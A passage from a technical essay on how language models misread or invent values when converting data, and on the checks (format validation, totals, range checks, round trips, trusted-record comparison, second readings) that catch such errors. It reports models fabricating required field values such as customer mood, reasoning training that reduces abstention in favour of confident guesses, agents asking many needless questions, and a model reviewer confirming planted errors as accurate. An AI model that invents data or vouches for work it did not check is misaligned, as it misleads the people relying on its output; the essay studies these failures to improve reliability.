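A second set of inputs shows which fields are the most dangerous. Usman gave the models support tickets from phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When the format required the customer's mood from a fixed list, GPT-5.5 supplied one in all 20 attempts, inferring for instance from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". In the field for a quotation it never invented anything and wrote that no quote was available. A text field has room for a doubt, while a list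 of permitted values does not. Most fields in a data conversion are closer to the second kind. A numeric field called `price` can't hold the remark that the amount may or may not include tax. (This goes a step beyond the experiment, in which the evidence was missing altogether rather than open to two readings.)

Allowing "unknown" in every field solved the problem for GPT-5.5 and nearly always for Opus, but most of the weaker models rarely used the option. Usman tested this further on five open-weight models, using software that forces a model's output to fit the format. The models could choose "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty. In 203 outputs they never did either for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, but they used "insufficient evidence" 12 times for the level of controversy, after giving full answers in other fields. Usman concludes that the models are unwilling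 to use the option where it would mean giving up an answer. But the counts would look the same if the models had just learned to fill in certain familiar fields.

Instructions don't reliably make up for a strict format. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. When the format had required fields, the same instruction changed nothing for four of the six models Usman tested, including GPT-5.5. Each model had only ten attempts, but the effect was all or nothing, and for phi-4 the instruction removed every invention.

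Some formats come with instructions to enter a false value when the model can't find the real one. The prompt for *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, does this for required fields with no default in the schema. The model must fill a text field with hash characters, which a reader will recognise as a placeholder. For a field with a fixed list of values, it must enter the first value on the list. If the field is a currency and the list begins with US dollars, the model must record every unreadable currency as US dollars, and the record looks complete.

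Checking that the output has the right format doesn't expose a misreading. According to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all current models can produce valid JSON, but the best one got only 83.0% of the values right when extracting them from text. This score doesn't show that the format caused the errors.

### Training and scoring that reward an answer

A model learns during training which responses earn a reward. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always pays, because even a small chance of being right is worth more than zero. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then pays on average only if

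*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong amount in an invoice does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 91% confident.

The best evidence that training has this effect comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. A caveat or a clarifying question counts as abstaining, so abstaining here is similar to flagging.

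DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1 are reasoning models that their developers made by giving ordinary models additional training. Compared with those ordinary models, this training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even for mathematics and science. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then filled in the missing fact and gave a definite answer. Allowing them to reason for longer generally made abstention even worse.

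Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. The model abstained less often after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Comparing a model with its own earlier version comes much closer to showing a cause than comparing models from different companies, but it doesn't show what about that stage caused the drop. The reward may encourage guessing, or the practice problems may all have had solutions, giving the model no reason to decline.

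Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) made models abstain more often but did not solve the problem. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so the main problem on these questions was that they abstained too little. The judge, a small language model, agreed with human labels in 88% of the cases checked, and all the models tested are now old.

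More recent figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which asks models factual questions on many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a model that declines every question it can't answer correctly has a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

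These rates are comparable only within one version of the test. Argon had a rate of 15% in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, and it attributes the subsequent changes in overall scores to the new question set rather than to the models.

The overall score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. From the published scores and rates one can work out roughly how each model divided its responses:

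| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 |

Argon and Opus have almost the same score, although Opus gave about eight times as many wrong answers. A test that counted only right answers would put Opus 17 points ahead. If a test deducted three points for each wrong answer, Argon would score 42 and Opus 13. Developers training models for these two tests would want opposite behaviour from them.

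The figures from Artificial Analysis are only correlational, since these models differ in far more than their rewards. But they still show that a capable model doesn't have to guess, because Carbon led the firm's overall ranking in October with a rate of 11%. The figures concern facts recalled from memory, and a model that avoids guessing there may still guess what an ambiguous column means. Usman found that this restraint doesn't carry over reliably even between similar tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of attempts but never invented the words or mood of a customer.

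### The cost of needless flags

A model could avoid silence by attaching a question to every field, but many of the questions would be needless. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent turned engineers' written briefs into settings for software that computes the shape of a mechanical part. Letting it ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings and spoiled none of its right results, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that had already stated everything. When it was limited to asking about points it had itself marked as assumptions, the needless questions disappeared. However, it got three fewer results right because it failed to ask about some of the assumptions it had marked. A model from a second provider, with the same tool and similar instructions, asked questions at a different rate.

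*Ambig-DS* found the same trade-off. Agents told to ask freely asked about most of the ambiguous tasks, but also about many complete ones. Their needless questions were mostly about style, facts already in the prompt or data, or extra guidance outside the task. Telling agents to ask sparingly removed most of these questions, but also many useful ones. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for what makes a question useful or when to stop asking.

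Needless flags do the most harm when misreadings are rare. Suppose a file has 1,000 fields and the model misreads 10. It flags 9 of those 10, but also 10% of the 990 it reads correctly, so only 9 of its 108 flags are real. After checking a dozen and finding one error, many people will stop checking. A test in which every task is broken would not reveal this problem, because it has no correct readings to flag needlessly, and the same model would appear to be right 90% of the time.

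Refusals can also disrupt an automated process. When Haiku and Opus refused to fill in Usman's form, they mostly replied in prose, which a program that expects JSON treats as a crash. On the support tickets, Opus instead returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. The receiving program would still reject it, but an engineer could write a rule that sends such replies to a person.

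A model can flag an assumption without stopping work. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask and wait, agents that ask but proceed, and agents that state an assumption and proceed. A blocking question can hold up a job overnight, whereas a stated assumption such as "ages taken from the first of two columns headed 'Your Age'" takes seconds to read. Stating the assumption is enough if someone reads the answer before acting on it, which doesn't happen in an unattended pipeline.

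Whether a flag is worthwhile depends on how likely a misreading is and how much trouble it would cause. If a question takes someone two minutes to answer and an undetected error takes five hours to fix, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 0.7%. If the error takes four minutes to fix, that threshold rises to 50%. Models rarely have these time estimates, so the person who sets up the system has to supply them.

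*AgentHabit* judges an agent by how it responds to the first missing fact that could change the result. Flagging only facts that could change the result would also prevent many needless flags. A program can often check this by calculating the answer under both readings. In the workbook with two columns called "Total Score", the average score is 3.93 with one column and 3.96 with the other, so for most purposes asking which column to use would waste the user's time. The share of high performers is 58% or 70%, depending on the column, so in that case the program needs to ask.

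## Checks by arithmetic, declared meaning and outside records

Models flag few of their own misreadings, so ordinary programs have to do much of the checking. A program can compare converted data with a format, the original file or records from elsewhere, or check it for internal consistency. These checks take little computation and give the same result every time, but they cannot expose an assumption that is built into both sides of the comparison.

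### Formats and check digits

Format validation checks each value against the type and permitted values in a schema. It stops text in a numeric field or a date in month 13, but a value can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. GPT-5.4 came first overall in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. Its output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right and 46.9% of its records had no errors. The best score for values was 67.2% on text from PDF pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict and counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American".

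Two other benchmarks found the same gap. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), human reviewers changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%) in 100 model-written records that all fitted their schemas. In one subject area of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDFs, models produced valid output 90% of the time but passed only 12.5%. Omissions, inventions and differences in wording also count as errors in these tests, so only part of each gap is misreading.

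A checksum is a stricter kind of format check. To check an international bank account number (IBAN), a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces letters with numbers and divides by 97. The remainder must be 1, a test that catches nearly all typing errors. Helwig (2026) points out in *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* that a column of valid IBANs is strong evidence of the kind of value it holds but no evidence of its business role, because payers' and payees' accounts both pass the test.

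Such checks can still help a model decide when to abstain. Helwig removed the column names from public databases and had a model recover what people had written about each column. Used directly, the model described 94% of the columns and scored 0.223 for recovering the full field names. A second version gave the model evidence from checksums and value patterns and told it to abstain without good grounds. It described 42% of the columns and scored 0.475 on those. The evidence did not improve the descriptions of the 283 columns that both versions described, so the gain came from leaving out the guesses. The same instruction worked much less well with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which described 82% of the columns. Helwig then moved the rule from the prompt into code, which eliminated descriptions without supporting evidence for every model tested.

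### Totals and dimensions

If a file lists amounts of 1,250, 840 and 2,100 and gives their total as 4,190, a program can add up the converted rows and compare the result with that total. A missing row makes the sum too small, and a join that repeats rows makes it too large. Sums across columns can expose swapped fields, as in the invoice file with two fields called `total`. A row count can also help, because lost and repeated rows can cancel out in the sum.

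A uniform scale error passes. If a model misreads every amount by a factor *c*, it misreads the total by the same factor, and

*c*·*a*₁ + *c*·*a*₂ + … + *c*·*a*ₙ = *c*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

holds whatever *c* is. The three amounts above add up to 4,190 in dollars, in yen and in thousands of either. The same is true of quantity times price, and of a balance sheet. Totals reveal a wrong scale only if it affects some of the amounts and not others, or if one number comes from outside the file, such as the sum that actually left the bank account.

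Dimensional analysis tests whether an equation combines quantities of compatible kinds. It rejects adding a room's width to its floor area, because one is a length and the other a length squared. It would miss a mix-up between metres and millimetres, because both are lengths. Pounds of force and newtons are both forces, so it would also have passed the figures that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. It can't distinguish dollars from euros if the program treats both simply as money, or a percentage from a fraction, because percentages and fractions have no dimension.

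Combining dimensions with the numbers themselves makes for a more powerful check. Suppose a file gives a room's width as 4,000, its length as 5,000 and its area as 20. Width times length is 20,000,000, which is a million times the stated area. A factor of 1,000 in length becomes a factor of a million in area, so the sides are probably in millimetres and the area in square metres. If the file had given the area in square millimetres, the numbers would have agreed and the check could not have identified the unit.

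### Ranges

A range check rejects values outside plausible limits. How large an error has to be before it shows depends on how far apart the limits are. Suppose genuine orders run from 10 to 100,000 dollars and spread evenly over the powers of ten, with as many between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If a misreading multiplies an order by *f*, the share of errors that exceed the upper limit is

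log *f* / log(100,000 / 10)

| Misreading | Factor | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Single units taken for thousands | 1,000 | 75% |
| Lakh taken for crore | 100 | 50% |
| Euros taken for marks at the wrong end of a conversion | 1.96 | 7% |
| 20% tax added twice | 1.2 | 2% |

Narrower limits catch more errors but also reject real orders. With limits of 100 and 10,000, half of the real orders in this example would fail. Checking a whole column's median against last month's allows tighter limits, because medians vary less than single orders. The plausibility check in the dark matter collection caught an error of six orders of magnitude, which is large enough for even loose limits to catch.

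In the Veterans Affairs review, a range check on single contracts would probably have accepted the $34 million value, an ordinary amount for a federal contract. Counting repeated values would have worked better, since it is hard to explain why about 1,100 contracts would have the same total.

### Converting back and tracing to the source

In a round trip, a program converts a record into another format and back, then compares the result with the original. Ding (2026), in *LLM-Rosetta*, gives an exact definition for a tool that translates requests between the formats of different AI providers. The trip is lossless if

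from(to(*x*)) = *x*

for every valid record *x*, where "=" means identical content apart from spacing and the order of keys. This tests whether the conversion is reversible, and a wrong conversion can be perfectly reversible. Suppose a sensor reports 18.5°C and a converter takes it for Fahrenheit. It computes (18.5 − 32) / 1.8 and stores −7.5°C. Converting back gives 1.8 × (−7.5) + 32 = 18.5, and the test passes. Swapping two price fields and swapping them back passes as well.

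Round trips expose lost information, such as a dropped field, a rounded amount or two categories merged into one. But a tool can pass by storing details it hasn't converted and restoring them on the way back. In one of its modes, Ding's converter does this with provider-specific details, which it keeps in a side field. This is useful for returning a request unchanged, but it doesn't show that a different provider would have received those details in a form it could use.

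A failed round trip doesn't prove a misreading. *Orchestrating Black-Box Schema Converters* (Neubauer, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that translate between languages for describing data. XML distinguishes attributes from elements and JSON does not, so converting XML to JSON and back may lose the distinction even if every field kept its meaning. The paper also reports a converter that produced an empty set of rules whenever the input lacked certain annotations. Counting the elements before and after conversion would catch that failure.

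Tracing follows a reported figure back to the cell it came from. This exposes invented figures and shows a reviewer where to look, but it doesn't establish that the cell was the right one. Yahalom and Madnick (1997), in *Towards a Management Framework for Data Semantic Conflicts*, describe two sources that list IBM's employees at the end of 1995. One has 290,215 and the other 225,347, because only the first includes subsidiaries. Both figures trace to a correct cell, but using the second makes sales per employee 29% higher.

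### Comparing with records from a trusted source

Many of these blind spots disappear if some of the same records also exist in a source whose meaning is known. A company might compare a supplier's file with its own ledger of what it paid. In this invented example, it divides each ledger amount in dollars by the amount in the file:

| File | Date | Amount in file | Ledger, dollars | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
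| Supplier A | 15 January | 1,250 | 1,250,000 | 1,000 |
| | 15 January | 840 | 840,000 | 1,000 |
| | 15 April | 2,100 | 2,100,000 | 1,000 |
| Supplier B | 15 January | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1.04 |
| | 15 January | 840 | 873.60 | 1.04 |
| | 15 April | 2,100 | 2,289 | 1.09 |
| | 15 July | 600 | 696 | 1.16 |

Supplier A's ratio is exactly 1,000 in every row, so its amounts are in thousands. Supplier B's ratio is the same for two payments on one day but changes between dates, as an exchange rate would. Published rates for those dates can identify the currency. A steady ratio could still reflect a currency difference, because some governments fix their exchange rate. A change in a tax rate or discount could also make the ratio vary over time.

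Ratios that vary without a pattern suggest a wrong field or wrongly paired records. For the VA contracts, dividing the model's figure of $34 million by the true value would give about 971 for a contract worth $35,000 and 17 for one worth $2 million. No single error in unit or currency would explain both ratios. Someone could have checked the model's figures against the public databases this way before using the list.

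Lu, Fan and colleagues (1997) turned this idea into a procedure in *Discovering and Reconciling Semantic Conflicts*. A program first pairs records that describe the same thing and looks for columns whose values rise and fall together. A person then decides which of those columns should mean the same thing. The program then uses regression, a method for fitting a formula to data, to find the rule that converts one column into the other.

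They judge the regression's fit by *R*², which is 1 when the formula matches every record exactly. Scientists fitting a law to measurements accept a lower value because measurements contain errors. A difference in units or tax applies to every record in the same way, so if the data are clean, the right rule should give exactly 1, and a lower value means the formula is missing something.

They tested this on 1,000 artificial hotel records, with room rates before tax in one database and after tax in the other. When the tax rate was available, the program found the correct rule:

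local rate = remote rate + 0.01 × tax rate × remote rate

They then deleted the tax rates. The best single formula was 1.07 × remote rate − 0.88, with an *R*² of 0.991, which would be an excellent fit in most fields. But in a state without tax, the formula converts a $200 rate to $213. Because the fit was not exact, the program split the records by each category in turn. Splitting by breakfast or facilities didn't help, but splitting by state gave an exact fit in each one, with ratios such as 1.09 and 1.04.

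A third test used 500 artificial stock records. The program found that one trading volume was exactly 1,000 times the other. It found no exact formula for prices until it split the records by currency, and then it recovered the exchange rate for each of the five currencies.

The procedure needs records with shared identifiers, clean values and a rule that simple arithmetic can express. The groups must also be large enough for a perfect fit to be informative. The 40 states had about 25 hotels each, so a ratio that fitted every hotel in a state was evidence of a real rule. If the program had split the data by hotel, each group would have held a single record and every ratio would have fitted perfectly. Lu and colleagues also note that finding a ratio does not establish what it stands for. A uniform 6% might be a state's hotel tax, but the numbers alone are not enough to confirm that.

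The trusted source also has to be independent, because a ledger loaded with the same faulty converter will match the file even where both are wrong. And the records found in both have to resemble the rest of the file, because a comparison based on last year's invoices can't reveal that the supplier switched currency in January.

### Writing the meaning down

A new supplier may have no overlapping records, so someone has to state what the fields mean. A *data dictionary* lists each field with its description, unit and codes. Yahalom and Madnick split such an entry into a definition of what the field covers, such as whether net sales include excise tax, and a representation, which consists of the currency, scale factor and date format. Siegel and colleagues' semantic values store the unit with each value, which keeps the representation from getting lost, but the definition still has to be written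 in words.

A declaration can itself be wrong, and their example apparently contains a wrong one by accident. It gives Exxon's 1995 net sales as 107,893,000 in one source and 121,804,000 in another, and attributes the difference to excise tax. But it declares a scale factor of 1 for the first source and 1,000 for the second, which would make the sales $108 million in one and $122 billion in the other. A program that trusted the declarations would calculate the second figure as 1,129 times the first, with a factor of 1,000 from the mistaken scale and 1.129 from the tax. Comparing records can therefore test the documentation as well as the model.

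A *semantic layer* goes further than a dictionary and records how a business calculates things, such as which table counts as online sales and whether revenue excludes cancelled orders. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* distinguishes two forms. One is a document that the model reads along with the question. In the other, the model may only ask for terms that the layer defines, and a program turns the request into a database query. The second form enforces the definitions and returns an error for anything undefined. According to a test by the software company dbt Labs that the paper cites, failures with this form were typically refusals, while models writing their own queries failed with confident wrong numbers. (Cube, which produced the paper, and dbt Labs both sell semantic layers.)

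Asking the supplier is slower, but no other remedy provides the fact needed to choose between the two readings of the price list. The question should be one the supplier can't misunderstand. "Is the amount to pay 612 or 510?" is better than "What does `price` mean?", because the supplier may answer the second question with "the unit price".

### How much written meaning helps

The effect of documentation on accuracy varies enormously between studies. Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2025), in *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation*, worked with the drug-safety database of GSK, a pharmaceutical company, and a guide by its own experts. Giancotti, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *DataAtlas*, had a model write a data dictionary for intensive-care records. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, gave agents descriptions of 17 datasets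 and hints about their faults, then took both away. Cube's own test used a four-kilobyte guide to a retail dataset. The share of questions answered correctly was:

| Study | Questions | Without the added text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter and colleagues | 60 | 8.3% | 78.3% |
| Giancotti and colleagues | 25 | 52% | 88% |
| *Semantic Layers* (three models) | 100 | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |
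| Ma and colleagues (three agents) | 104 | 43–55% | 48–57% |

The 70-point gain at GSK came partly from retrieval. GPT-4 saw only the seven best-matching pieces, of about 1,000 characters each, from documentation that included a 290-page list of tables, so without the guide it may often not have received the tables it needed. *Semantic Layers* reports that when a further run kept only the 33 tables the questions required, half of the queries still failed, compared with 8.3% when the model had the guide. So the guide probably did more than narrow the search. For example, it explained that follow-up letters to patients are attachments whose classification contains "FU Attempt", which nobody could guess from the table definitions.

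The dictionary in Giancotti and colleagues' study came from the tables, so it can't have added outside facts. The model that wrote it saw sample values and statistics, while the comparison run had only the schema. Much of the improvement may therefore come from access to the data.

A dictionary written by a model can also turn a guess into documentation. The first row of the paper's sample output describes a column named "Patient/ICU stay/ICU day", with values such as 5257/1/2. DataAtlas classified it as a date and described it as a timestamp, but the name suggests patient 5257, first stay, second day. Someone who reads only the dictionary has no reason to doubt the entry, and a program that follows it would read 5257 as a year. Giancotti and colleagues report that their experts found most descriptions correct, and recommend using the output alongside expert work, not in place of it.

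The main evidence against relying on documentation is the small effect it had in Ma and colleagues' study. Removing the descriptions and hints lowered GPT-5.5's score by two points and the other two agents' scores by five. The agents could query the databases, and without descriptions they made three to nine more tool calls per attempt to find the information they needed. There was also less for documentation to fix, since the researchers attribute only 11% of the wrong answers to choosing the wrong data and most of them to bad plans and faulty code.

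The hints helped in some cases and hurt in others, which the averages conceal. One agent had the right answer but discarded it because of a hint about damaged linking codes, although the hint concerned other questions. On federal spending data, agents without the hint never discovered the damaged codes and returned wrong answers. *MCI-SQL* (2026) likewise found that some kinds of metadata were crucial for writing queries, but adding more did not help.

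These results are consistent if documentation mainly helps with facts that the model can't get from the data. People need those facts too. *Semantic Layers* reports that on the BIRD test set, a one-sentence hint per question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' accuracy from 72.4% to 93.0%. The experts gained as much as the model, so a good part of the model's shortfall came from missing information rather than a lack of skill.

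### Shared vocabularies or models that bridge the gaps

One remedy for data with no stated meaning is to require suppliers to label it with terms from a shared vocabulary before it is exchanged. In *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026) argue for this. They gave two agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 58 search requests, such as "air quality baltimore". One agent searched the open web, and the other searched 90 million datasets whose publishers had described them with schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web pages. The second agent's precision in finding usable datasets was 65.7% higher, but the first answered 40% more questions. A fifth of the open-web results were articles and reports that discuss data instead of supplying it.

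The study concerns finding datasets, not interpreting their columns, and its authors work at Google, which runs the search engine for labelled datasets. It also found that publishers who shared a vocabulary didn't use it consistently. To get a reliable collection, Google had to filter out roughly 80% of the pages with dataset labels because the labels were invalid or misused.

Marro and Torr would let models bridge the differences because standards arrive slowly, but they accept a compromise in which services use established vocabularies where feasible and models handle the gaps and odd cases. Yahalom and Madnick explained in 1997 why suppliers might never converge. Financial data services compete, follow different national accounting rules, and have customers whose programs and habits depend on the existing definitions. Neubauer and colleagues add that no single language is likely to express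 everything the specialised ones can.

One objection is that a model's inference comes without a guarantee. Neubauer and colleagues raise this about schema conversion, where a model may give different results for the same input, and they would use models to supplement fixed converters. But fixed converters have gaps too. Theirs produced a usable result in 43 of 60 tasks, and only 31 of those results were good.

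Ding's tool converts each provider's format to and from one neutral format, so no one has to write a converter for every pair. This works well because, as Ding found, the providers' formats already shared most of their meaning and differed mainly in notation. If two companies mean different things by net sales, however, a neutral format needs two fields, and someone still has to know which one to fill.

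The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because each is strongest on a different part of the problem. Models are good at recognising that `cust` and `client_no` mean the same thing, so waiting for a standard name would gain little. But they can't work out from the numbers whether a price includes tax. A supplier could state the unit, scale, currency, tax treatment and meaning of a row in a few lines, without adopting a standard vocabulary. The model would still interpret the names and formats, and comparing the data with a few known records could test whether the supplier's statements are true.

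### What each check can catch

The table assumes that a misreading affects every record in the same way, that the trusted source is independent, and that the declaration is correct:

| Check | Wrong field of the same type | Wrong unit or scale | Wrong currency | Different definition, such as tax included | Lost or repeated rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | No | No | No | No | No |
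| Totals within the file | If the fields should add up | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dimensional analysis | If the dimensions differ | No | No | No | No |
| Range check | If the sizes differ greatly | Large factors only | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Round trip | No | No | No | No | Usually |
| Tracing to the source cell | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comparison with a trusted source | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the values differ | If it should hold the same records |
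| Declared meaning | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the definition covers it | If it states what a row is |

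## Second readings, planted errors and the estimate of what was missed

Trusted records and written definitions rarely cover every field in a new file. For the remaining fields, the usual safeguard is a second reading by the same model, another model or a person. How much it helps depends on why the first reading was wrong.

### Readers who make the same mistake

Suppose a field has two possible readings, and three readers each choose the wrong one 10% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two of them do:

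3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three rely on the same false assumption, they go wrong together, and the vote still fails 10% of the time.

Voting works well against random slips. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking a model's most common answer over many attempts raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Voting can't help with the earlier price list, where nothing in the file shows whether `price` includes tax. If a model answers "excludes tax" in 80% of attempts, a vote over many attempts will return that answer nearly every time. The vote also hides the other 20%, the only visible sign of doubt, so reporting the split as a flag is better.

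Most cases lie between independent and identical errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two readers both accept. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, that share is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two readers have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and in about 2.5% when the correlation is 0.3. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker reader is also wrong in every case the better reader gets wrong.

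Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in one study. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and used small classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The error rates of the individual models mattered at least as much as their family.

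Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. If *ρ* is that correlation, a panel of *k* judges is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

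Choosing a diverse panel of models can help somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, but by at most 4.3 per 100 questions. Better models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

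None of these experiments involved fields or units. Errors in interpreting those may be at least as strongly correlated, because a misleading column name leads every reader to the same mistake. The false matches that survived majority voting in the hospital data also suggest this.

Contradictions can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. One could ask each of two models, in separate questions, whether a column is in single dollars and whether it is in thousands. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. In an illustration by Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true statement, which exposes the error. In the other 4, they hold the wrong view consistently, so the check can't distinguish their answers from agreement on the right one.

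### Reading the same table in a different order

A second reading is more useful if it differs from the first in some way. Zhang and colleagues found that whether a model detects a faulty row depends partly on where the row is in the table. Spacing had an especially large effect in a separate test on 41 Wikipedia tables, where Qwen-Turbo found all three blank cells in 80.5% of cases when they were close together and in 48.0% when they were far apart. Changing the row order for the second reading might therefore catch errors that the first one missed.

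Zhang and colleagues tested this by having models inspect each table five times, either in its original order or in five random orders. They pooled every row that at least one inspection had flagged. The share of 141 tables in which the pooled list contained every relevant faulty row was:

| Model | Five readings, same order | Five readings, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 38.3% | 58.2% |
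| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.0% | 66.7% |

Both methods used the same number of model calls. The difference for GLM-4.5-Air could be chance.

Pooling also worked better than voting. When Qwen Plus had to flag a row in at least two of the five shuffled copies, the share of complete lists fell from 78.7% to 68.8%, while precision rose only from 72.5% to 73.6%. But pooling produces false alarms. The pooled readings flagged at least one row in 10 of the 13 further tables where no faulty row affected the answer.

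Zhang and colleagues also measured how much it helps a model to know where the errors are. For 154 tables, annotators identified the relevant errors and decided whether to correct each value or drop its row. The models then answered the same questions about the original table, a version with the faulty cells marked, and a repaired version. With code, they got these shares right:

| Model | Original | Errors marked | Repaired |
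|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, which could be chance. Repairing them added another 39.0 to 59.1 points. Scores on the repaired tables were nearly perfect, as expected, because the annotators had already made all the difficult decisions and only the calculation was left. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from deciding what to do with a faulty value. Some of it may reflect defensible decisions that differed from the accepted one.

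Zhang and colleagues combined their findings into one procedure. A model inspects five shuffled copies of a table, receives the pooled list of suspected errors with detailed instructions for checking and treating each one, and then answers the question. On the full set of 313 tables, accuracy rose by between 3.8 points for GPT-5 Mini, which could be chance, and 18.5 points for MiniMax-M2.5. The larger gain overstates the improvement because it is measured against MiniMax's score with code (32.6%). MiniMax had scored 44.4% without code, and the new procedure's 51.1% is only 6.7 points above that.

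Qwen Plus's scores show roughly where the gain came from. It scored 54.0% with code alone, 57.5% with the instructions but no list of suspects, 60.7% with a list from five identical readings, and 64.9% with a list from five shuffled ones. The difference between identical and shuffled readings could be due to chance. Even when the shuffled list contained every relevant faulty row, Qwen Plus answered 39 of 111 questions wrongly.

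Shuffling the rows leaves the column names and unit notes unchanged, so it is unlikely to correct a wrong assumption about what a column means. The second reader needs different evidence for that, such as the documentation or another file from the same supplier.

### Models as reviewers

A second model can check the first reader's work instead of reading the source afresh. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ten documents about planning policy. A researcher had recorded facts and quotations from each document in a spreadsheet. The model compared the spreadsheet with the documents and correctly judged it accurate. The team then planted errors in the spreadsheet and asked the model to check it again.

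The model caught 2 of 39 planted errors. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. The altered spreadsheet gave every document the same type of policy objective, which was wrong for seven of them, and the model confirmed all seven. It missed that the contents of two columns, and of some rows, had been swapped, and even cited page numbers as sources for the misplaced entries. It identified one of four random sentences as not belonging to the document.

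Without the planted errors, the model's first verdict would have looked like useful confirmation. Stewart-Evans and colleagues conclude that the model compared the spreadsheet with the documents only to a limited extent. They ran the test once, on a single model that is now more than two years old, and gave it five documents at a time with long instructions. A current model working on one document at a time would probably do better, but this would need to be tested in the same way.

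Newer models did much better on simpler material. In *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, Plazotta and Klettke (2026) planted contradictions in tables of invented customers, such as an age that didn't fit the date of birth. Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, found on average 90.0% of the contradictions in tables of 100 customers and 80.7% in tables of 2,000. These figures don't count false alarms.

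The number of errors the models found depended heavily on the kind Plazotta and Klettke had planted. Between 70% and 90% of the missed errors were streets that did not belong to the stated city. The models had no such trouble with cities listed in the wrong country. In another test, most commercial models found every unrelated word, such as "tree", in lists of up to 1,000 colours. Testing a reviewer only with errors like "tree" would therefore greatly overestimate how many wrong streets it catches.

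### How often people make such errors

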